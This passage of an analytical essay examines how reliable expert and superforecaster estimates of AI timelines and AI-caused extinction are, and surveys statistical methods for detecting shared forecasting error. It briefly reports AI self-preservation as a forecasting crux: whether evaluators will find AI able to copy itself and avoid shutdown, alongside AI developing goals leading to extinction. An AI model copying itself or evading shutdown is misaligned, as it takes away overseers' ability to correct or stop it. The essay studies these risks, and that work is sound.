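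Median dates need more careful interpretation than probabilities because they drift later as time passes without AGI. In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median was about 2.5 years away. If he had learned only that AGI did not arrive that year, and had kept his median 2.5 years away, the date would have moved one year later. It moved about three and a half years, so most of the change had other causes. His 2026 revisions did not continue in the same direction.

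The LEAP panel offers a cleaner test because the same people answered the same question twice. They rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the average answer rose between mid-2025 and spring 2026 from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

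A single upward revision is consistent with learning from a year of fast progress. The superforecasters' revision is more suspicious, because they had underestimated AI in 2021 and 2022, and an observer who knew this could have guessed in mid-2025 which way they would move. They also ended up close to where the experts had started. The institute plans to keep surveying the panel, so it can check whether people who revised upwards once tend to do so again, which would mean they are correcting too slowly.

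Todd and Cotra describe how such a slow correction might arise. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge, though the result would have surprised him whichever trend continued. Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, faced a similar choice in January 2026. The old trend implied a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast only 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for the best model in January, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too low. Hedging between two trends leads to predictable errors if forecasters don't give the new trend more weight as evidence for it builds up.

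## Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction

Forecasters cannot build a track record on human extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. By contrast, forecasters who misjudge a benchmark or a company's revenue find out within a few years.

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If AI has not caused extinction by then, that will be almost no evidence that the superforecasters' estimate was better. The experts gave that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%, a ratio of only 1.03 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour.

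In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) also point to "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", meaning it is hard to find earlier events that would show who is on the right track. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such percentages sound scientific although no data support them. Nobody can derive them from past frequencies, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and any decision implies some rough probability.

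The probability of a single event, such as human extinction from AI, has no true value that anyone can look up, so error here means an estimate's distance from the probability that a well-informed, unbiased person would give on present evidence. Researchers can't measure that distance, but they can check whether answers depend on the question's wording or on who responds, and whether the same people made errors on related questions.

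### Four questions to AI researchers

In the 2023 survey of AI authors, each respondent got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also got a broader question, in which they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The medians and means come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

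| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI has an "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

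Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the respondents who got the question about control gave higher answers on average. If the answers to both questions were about equally spread out, the gap between the means is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

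The question about HLMI's impact should have produced the highest answers, since it asked respondents to assume HLMI exists and covered other terrible outcomes besides extinction. But its mean was the lowest, at little more than half the mean for AI advances in general. Respondents had to split their probability between this outcome and four others, which probably lowered their answers. Some may also not have considered disempowerment extremely bad. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the extinction questions as mostly consistent and close to those on HLMI's impact, which is fair for the medians but less so for the means.

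### Means, medians and round numbers

For AI advances in general, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

Suppose ten people answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 50% and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%, both close to the survey's figures. If the person who said 80% changes to 20%, the mean falls to 10.4% but the median stays the same.

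With 1,321 answers, the sampling error of the survey's mean is only about 1.2 percentage points either way, but using the median instead changes the result by 11 points.

The medians also depend on respondents' preference for round numbers. On the question about AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more, and the median was 5% because hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%. On the question about control, 51% gave 10% or more, so the median was 10%. A difference of four percentage points in the share giving 10% or more doubled the median, while the mean was only a fifth higher.

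A median can stay the same when opinions change. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. Rounding can create a shared error. Respondents who consider extinction extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. If many of them do this, averaging can't remove the exaggeration.

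### When people see the odds of rare events

Grace and colleagues cite an experiment from the 2022 tournament's report that suggests this exaggeration could be enormous. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million when the question included example odds of rare events. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

Without examples, people may choose a small whole percentage, and with examples they may choose something close to the odds they have just read. The experiment shows that the public has no stable estimate, but it can't show whether the lower answers are more accurate.

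It is unclear whether experts react the same way, because none of the questions to AI authors included example odds. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect is possible but that quantitative training may reduce it. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates.

The tournament offers some indirect evidence on whether experts exaggerate the risk. Participants also estimated the chance of extinction from natural causes by 2100, which the superforecasters put at 0.0043%. After months of working with such small numbers, AI experts still gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI. It is therefore implausible that experts exaggerate the risk by a factor of a million, though they could exaggerate it by a factor of two or five.

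### Experts and superforecasters

The table shows the tournament's medians for AI, as Hadshar reports them. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
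| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The last row comes from a follow-up survey that only some participants answered. Without the assumption about AGI, the superforecasters in this group had given 0.225% and the experts 2%, about nine times as high. With the assumption, the experts' estimate was still six times as high, so the two groups' disagreement is not mainly about when AGI will arrive.

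Karger and colleagues found that four months of debate hardly changed either side's views. The organisers had hoped that forecasting skill would help show whom to believe. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of AI experts, though the latter group contained only five people. Superforecasters also did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, which may be because they belong to a small community whose members know one another's views.

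Accuracy on questions that have resolved is a better measure of skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between this accuracy and participants' estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The more accurate forecasters therefore did not tend to be more or less worried than the others.

A weak relationship could still exist, because luck affects accuracy scores and lowers the measured correlation. If luck accounted for half the variance in the scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21. Only 38 questions had resolved, most had nothing to do with AI, and some had related outcomes, so luck could have played a large part.

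### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

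Participants in the debate estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. It is unclear whether the debate caused even the fall to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

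Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The groups also agreed that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed mainly about four things:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area
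- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would be difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being.

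The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Another informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this question was informative mostly because such a change would suggest that important new evidence had appeared. Listening to peers for that reason is sensible, but it also means that 11 people who agree are not 11 independent sources.

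### Reasons to suspect the estimates are too high

People who worry about AI may be more likely to study its risks, attend events about them and answer surveys. The effect can be very large in a self-selected audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University whose main question was almost the same as the AI authors' question about AI advances in general. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with the AI authors' 5%. The Harvard survey took place more than two years later and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but these differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

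Public statements have the same problem, and they often describe different events. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because these estimates differ in period and conditions, their average would not estimate the chance of any particular event.

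Selection was probably much weaker in the 2023 survey of AI authors, whose invitation described the topic vaguely. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. But the great majority of those invited did not answer. If these nonrespondents would have averaged 8% on the question about AI advances in general, the average for everyone invited would be about 9%, rather than the respondents' 16.2%.

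The survey seems to show a strong link between how much respondents had thought about AI's impacts and how concerned they were. Among those who had thought about these impacts "a lot" or "a great deal", 71% gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the subject might make people worried, or worried people might think about it more.

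However, the figure of 71% conflicts with the rest of the survey. If it were correct, about 1,000 people in the two groups, which had 1,113 and 621 members, would have given more than 10%. Only about 1,030 of the whole sample of 2,704 gave 10% or more, so only about 30 of the other 970 respondents, or 3%, could have done so. That is hardly believable for people who had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount. The survey's appendix also reports a median of 5% on this question for both those who had thought more and those who had thought less, which is impossible for a group in which 71% answered more than 10%.

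The answers about extinction are more believable. The median was 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among the rest. This gap is consistent with some selection by concern, but it leaves much less room for bias than the gap between 71% and 34%. The sample's regional imbalance worked in the opposite direction. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America.

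### Reasons to suspect they are too low

AI researchers have a professional interest in believing that their work is safe, which could lower their estimates. We might expect this bias to be stronger in industry, where people often have more money at stake, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Both groups could still share this bias, because academics' careers also depend on AI.

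AI researchers are willing to call for restrictions on their own work. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that professional interest doesn't stop people from speaking out, though someone can support a slowdown and still underestimate the danger.

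A second possible cause is reliance on base rates from past years. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption works well for many forecasts, as the no-change rule's success in the 2022 tournament showed. But no past year included AI more capable than people, so humanity's long record of survival is weak evidence about what would happen if such AI existed.

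The concerned group started from a different base rate, the extinction of many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. This comparison is also loose, since the mammals did not design humans or have a chance to test them first. The choice of comparison largely determines the estimate, and everyone who makes the same choice shares whatever error it contains.

### Faster progress and higher risk

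The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks, and it is tempting to conclude that they underestimated the risk too. Ignoring extinction caused by less capable AI, the risk is a product of two probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction, given AGI)

Faster progress makes AGI more likely by any given date, which could raise estimates of extinction risk. When superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. If their only mistake was to doubt that AGI would arrive by 2070, their original estimate was too low by a factor of about four, and the corrected 1% is still below the experts' original 2%.

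The other probability, of extinction given AGI, could rise or fall. Rapid progress would raise it by leaving less time for safety research. It could fall if the new systems turn out to be easier to control than people had feared, or if their abilities alarm governments into acting.

Between 2022 and 2023, AI authors' 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%. If their probability of HLMI by some date rose from 50% to 80% over the same period, their implied probability of HLMI arriving by that date and having an extremely bad outcome would have risen only from 7% to 7.2%. They may have been wrong to become less worried, but a record of underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't show that they were.

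### Errors common to both sides

The two groups' estimates, 20% and 0.12%, are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong, but their errors may still be correlated. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration gave powerful AI about a 90% chance by 2100. If some obstacle that neither group considered makes the right figure 30%, and nearly all the risk comes from such AI, both estimates of catastrophe are about three times too high and should be roughly 6.7% and 0.04%. The concerned group's estimate would still be about 170 times the sceptics', so we can't infer their shared error from the size of their disagreement.

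Averaging the two groups' estimates helps if the right answer lies between them, which is quite plausible when they are as far apart as 0.12% and 20%. The tournament's range of 0.38% to 3% is much narrower, so a shared mistake could more easily put the right answer outside it.

Close agreement can be even less informative. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI authors' question about AI advances in general. Their median answer was 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'. If the models were independent experts, the standard error of their average would be 0.3 points. But 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect the training data, including published polls. Answers varied less among newer models than among older ones. If researchers consult these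 models before they answer the next survey, its average will partly repeat the results of earlier surveys.

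## Ways to detect shared error and allow for it

An analyst can measure shared error on questions whose answers are known, rely less on judgment, give more weight to the best judges, or report a wider range. Recruiting more respondents doesn't reduce shared error, and four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament didn't remove it. Researchers in other fields have tried all four methods, and their results show what AI surveys would need to make them work.

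### Measuring shared error in election polls

Election polls are unusually well suited to measuring shared error, because several organisations poll the same race and their polls can then be compared with the vote. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level US elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, when voters changing their minds added little to the error.

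The polls' typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what their stated margins implied. A 95% margin should include the result 95% of the time, but it did so for only 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls. Pollsters usually calculate the margin from sampling error alone, so it leaves out other errors, such as a wrong guess about who will vote.

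Comparing polls of the same race with each other and with the result shows how much of their error is shared. Individual error scatters the polls around their average. If the average misses the result by more than individual error can explain, the rest of the miss is shared error.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues separated shared error from individual error with a model in which the shared error can change as election day approaches. When they tested the model on simulated polls with no shared error, the estimated shared error averaged only 0.2 points. They also simulated unbiased polls with twice the normal sampling variance. The averages of these polls were still closer to the election results than the averages of the real polls, so individual error alone could not explain the misses.

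The table shows their estimates in percentage points. The correlations assume that the shared errors are roughly normally distributed around zero. The last column is 1/ρ, the limit on the effective number of polls.

| Office | Average size of shared error | Typical individual error | Correlation ρ between polls' errors | Limit on effective number of polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
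| Governor | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| President | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 3.1 |

The Senate races had about seven polls each. If the polls' errors came only from sampling and were independent, the average of seven would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. Including the shared error and the extra individual error raises the margin to about 5.6 points. Averaging still helps, since the margin for a single Senate poll should be more than 7 points.

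Shirani-Mehr and colleagues call the error shared by the polls in a race "bias", but its direction varied from race to race. Over all the elections, the errors centred near zero, so the polls did not consistently favour either party. In the notation used for experts, most of the shared error was s and very little was b. One would expect this, because pollsters see the results every two years and have strong reasons to correct a lasting tilt.

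Estimates of shared error depend on what the analyst counts as shared. For example, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues treated consistent differences between polling firms as individual error, but another analyst could treat them as bias. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022) warn in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* that typical models are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election.

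Doubling every margin of error because of this result would be a mistake. Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the poll study, agrees in the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. The stated margin shrinks as the sample grows, but shared error doesn't. A poll of 80,000 people would have a stated margin of about 0.35 points, and doubling it to 0.7 would leave it well below the usual shared error. In the earlier example of 2,778 AI experts, the interval was 0.6 years either way and the typical error was 11 years, so doubling the interval would be just as inadequate.

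Another commenter on the post reports a study of 6,375 polls from 318 Senate elections between 1990 and 2022. It found that errors had become smaller but more uniform. Pollsters seem to have reduced their individual errors more than their shared ones. A correlation measured on old surveys may therefore understate the correlation in new ones.

Analysts could apply the same method to AI forecasts if they had each respondent's answers to many questions with independent outcomes. The 2016 survey of AI authors asked about 32 narrow tasks and the 2022 tournament has 38 resolved questions, which is enough for a rough estimate. But many of the AI outcomes depended on the same advances in language models, so they count as far fewer independent tests. Analysts would also have to measure error on tasks such as writing essays and playing poker and then apply it to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI),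 a problem pollsters don't have because they apply their error on past elections to the next election.

### Forecasting from trends

A trend line doesn't depend on what experts believe, so their shared mistakes can't affect it. Researchers have tested forecasting from trends most thoroughly on the costs of energy technologies, using two rules. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. If the percentage in Wright's law is 20%, three doublings reduce the cost to 0.8³, or 51%, of its starting value.

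Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, used both rules to make forecasts from various past years, compared them with experts' forecasts, and checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019 for six technologies. The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to it for five of the six.

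However, the trend models mostly erred in the same direction as the experts. Both methods gave median cost forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the work. The team thinks policy and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector, which would give the five misses a common cause. The team also cautions that the comparison covers few technologies and at most ten years.

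Even a large collection of forecasts can all err in the same direction, as those for solar power did. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a system would have cost 77% as much after ten years as at the start, but it actually cost about 20% as much.

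The 2,905 projections came from only nine teams, and many of their models shared limits on how fast the technology could spread and floors below which its cost could not fall. Modellers added these constraints to keep the results plausible. Way and colleagues point out that such constraints always make projections for clean energy more pessimistic, and that actual costs repeatedly fell through the floors. The modellers did not intend their projections as forecasts, though many people used them that way.

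Way and colleagues favour a version of Wright's law that also predicts its own error. In tests on 50 technologies, with about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the actual errors closely matched the predicted ones. The method is likely to be less useful in practice, for two reasons. First, the tests on energy technologies used the production figures that later occurred, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Second, the method works for technologies that are steadily improving, which are a minority. The inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies stay roughly constant, and those of nuclear power have risen, so a forecaster must first judge whether a new technology belongs to the improving minority.

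Wind power gives a less favourable comparison for trends. *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs* (Wiser and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind experts, who expected costs to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and gave only a 10% chance to a fall of more than 40%. But between 2014 and 2019 alone, onshore wind costs fell by 28% to 36% and offshore wind costs by 28% to 49%. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) reports that costs fell faster than even the experts' low-cost scenario, and that nearly all other forecasts from the time were wrong too.

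Extrapolating past trends would not have predicted wind costs better than the experts did. Onshore wind costs had fallen by 10% to 20% with each doubling of capacity, but from 2014 to 2019 they fell by 35% to 46% per doubling. Offshore wind costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extending that trend would have predicted a further rise, while the experts expected a fall.

The 140 experts the team surveyed in 2020 predicted costs about half as high as the 2015 group had. But they expected roughly the same percentage reductions as before, starting from the new, lower cost. For onshore wind, their forecasts implied a fall of about 13% per doubling, close to the old trend. They adjusted for the unexpectedly low current costs but didn't expect costs to keep falling unusually fast. We don't yet know whether they were right.

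Experts may be more useful if they are asked about things they can judge better than costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit must be customised. The analyst then looks up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar thermal power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. Nobody has a comparable record for AI. To build one, researchers would have to identify the features that make a task easy to automate.

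METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can do with a given reliability, is one of the steady trends in AI and has been doubling regularly. But a trend doesn't show what level counts as HLMI. At 80% reliability, the time horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. If HLMI requires a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, AI would reach it in mid-2028 with a doubling time of four months, and in spring 2030 with a doubling time of seven. If HLMI requires a working year, the dates are late 2029 and mid-2032. Choosing the doubling time and the threshold takes judgment, and analysts who make the same choices will share any error in them. In the 2022 tournament, trend extrapolation did at least as well as the median forecaster, but most of those questions had no such threshold.

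### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

If some experts are reliably better than others, an analyst can give the better ones more weight. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, from the late 1980s, does this with *seed questions*. These come from the experts' field and have answers that the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert typically answers about ten seed questions, along with the questions of interest, by giving a median and a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

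Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain the two scores that determine the weights. *Statistical accuracy* measures how plausible an expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. For example, a well-calibrated expert has a 26% chance of having at least two of ten true values fall outside the 90% ranges, so two misses are no cause for concern. The chance of seven or more misses is about 1 in 110,000. *Informativeness* is higher for narrower ranges, which stops experts from scoring well by giving ranges too wide to miss often.

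The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores to get a weight, but gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below some threshold. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions, though sometimes only one expert is left.

Most experts do badly on the test. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected results for 516 experts from 49 studies, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the experts had results consistent with their stated probabilities at the usual 5% level.

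Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They repeatedly shuffled the answers within each panel, giving each imaginary expert a random mixture of real experts' answers. If skill didn't matter, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which suggests that some experts consistently performed better than others.

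The main dispute is whether performance weights also work on new questions. An analyst who chooses weights to fit ten seed questions will get good results on those ten. Robert Clemen raised this objection and tested it by leaving out one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the others and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Other researchers extended the test to 40 studies and found that the weights performed worse on questions not used to set them.

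Colson and Cooke replied with a different test, which sets the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scores them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of the 49 studies in the later collection. These results come from supporters of performance weighting, but if the two methods were equally good, the chance of 42 or more wins would be less than one in a million.

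On new questions, performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score because they gave much narrower ranges. Their statistical accuracy was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A user who mainly fears being overconfident might therefore prefer equal weights.

The weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. The analyst calculated the weights 560 times, leaving out a different set of three questions each time. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these calculations, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

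Some of the benefit of performance weighting is available without seed questions. The median of the performance-weighted distribution reduced prediction errors by 58% compared with an average of the experts' medians. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, and then taking the median, reduced errors by 29% compared with the same baseline. The AI Impacts surveys already average whole distributions.

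Seed questions would be easy to add to an AI survey. Respondents could forecast next year's benchmark scores, and a year later the organisers could weight each person's HLMI date by how accurate those forecasts were. This would help only if people who are good at forecasting benchmarks are also good at forecasting HLMI. In AI Digest's survey, however, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well, so weighting by accuracy would hardly have changed the HLMI date.

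Weighting also can't remove an error that everyone makes. Nearly all forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue for 2025, for example, so weighting would have helped little.

### Asking what other people will say

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method for finding the right answer when most people are wrong. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The analyst picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

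Suppose 100 people say whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty say yes. The other 40 know that the capital is Canberra, and say no. People who believe it is Sydney have no reason to expect much disagreement, so on average they predict that 85% will say yes. Those who know the answer also know that it is a common mistake, so they predict 65%. The group's average prediction is

0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 65% = 77%

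60% said "yes" and 40% said "no", but only 23% had been predicted to say "no". That makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct even though the majority chose "yes".

The method works here because the people who know the answer can imagine not knowing it, while the others are unaware that they lack information. It can therefore correct an error shared by a majority, but not one shared by everyone. If all 100 people had learned the wrong answer from the same textbook, they would all say yes and predict that nearly everyone else would too, so their predictions would not reveal the error.

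A minority's answer can also be surprisingly popular without being right. Suppose 95 people say that the Earth is round and predict that 99% will agree, while five say it is flat and predict that 90% will disagree. The average prediction for "flat" is about 1.5%, but 5% choose it, so the method picks "flat". This example violates Prelec and his colleagues' assumption that people reason correctly from their evidence. In practice, the analyst can't always tell whether a minority is informed or just stubborn.

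To use the method, AI survey organisers could ask each respondent whether HLMI will arrive before 2040 and what share of the others will say yes. But nobody knows when HLMI will arrive in the way that some people know the capital of Australia. The closest equivalent would be a group with better evidence, such as employees who have seen unreleased models. If more people said yes than respondents had predicted, those who said yes might have this better evidence, or they might be enthusiasts who know that their view is unpopular.

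The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, but it rewarded accurate predictions. The surprisingly popular method instead uses errors in such predictions, because those errors can reveal knowledge that the majority lacks.

### Making a combined probability more extreme

Averaged probabilities can be too cautious even when every forecaster reasons well. Suppose five people start from even odds on some event, and each has a separate clue that favours it by 2 to 1. Each forecasts 67%, so their average is also 67%. But someone who had all five clues would multiply the odds to get 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

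*Extremizing* corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%. A common way is to raise the odds to some power a:

new odds = (old odds)ᵃ

Extremizing a combined forecast means raising its odds to a power greater than 1. Raising odds of 2 to 1 to the power of 5 gives 32 to 1, the right answer for five separate clues that each give odds of 2 to 1. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, extremized its combined forecasts.

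Now suppose all five people have read the same report and have no other evidence. They again say 67%, but they have only one clue between them, so 67% is correct and extremizing it to 97% is a serious mistake. If the event has a 67% chance, extremizing raises the expected Brier score from 0.22 to 0.31, which is worse than answering 50%. The analyst sees the same five answers in both cases, so can't tell from them whether extremizing will help.

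The right power for raising the average forecast's odds depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If the errors in their evidence are normally distributed and every pair is equally correlated, the best power is the effective number of experts. For five forecasters with a correlation of 0.3, it is about 2.3, which turns an average of 67% into 83%. If the correlation is 1, the power is also 1 and the average should stay unchanged. AI researchers share much of their evidence, so a power anywhere near the number of respondents would be far too high.

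Extremizing is even riskier for an unlikely event, because the correct direction depends on what people believed before they looked at the evidence. Suppose a panel's average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is 5%, and the same power of 2.3 is used. If the panel started from even odds and the evidence lowered its estimate to 5%, pooling the evidence should lower it further, to about 0.1%. But if the panel started at 1% and the evidence raised its estimate to 5%, pooling should raise it further, to about 30%. Surveys don't record respondents' starting estimates, which probably differed.

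The averaging method used in the AI Impacts surveys has the opposite effect to extremizing. Adamczewski roughly reproduced its results by raising probabilities below 10% to 10%, lowering those above 90% to 90%, and then taking the geometric mean of the odds. Discounting very confident answers loses information if the respondents have good evidence, but protects against overconfidence if they don't.

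### Widening the range or shifting its centre

An analyst who can't improve a central estimate can still report how wrong it might be. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend this for polls, where pollsters could build past errors directly into the published margin of error. For AI surveys, analysts have to assume the size of the shared error.

In October 2023, AI authors gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 24 years away. Suppose the standard deviation of their shared error is a factor of two, so the wait could easily be half or twice as long. The one-standard-deviation range is then 12 to 48 years, or 2035 to 2071. If the logarithm of the error is normally distributed, HLMI has about a 68% chance of arriving in that range. For 95%, the factor is about 3.9 and the range is 2029 to 2116. A factor suits waiting times better than a fixed number of years, because subtracting 24 years from 2047 would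 give the date of the survey itself.

Past results don't settle whether two is the right factor. Rewording the HLMI question changed the wait from 17 years to 34, and the wait for full automation of labor was almost four times as long as the wait for HLMI. But Levermore found that lengthening or shortening all the waits in the 2016 survey by a factor of 1.5 made the forecasts for narrow tasks worse. The shared error across those tasks was probably smaller than a factor of two, although errors on different subjects partly cancelled.

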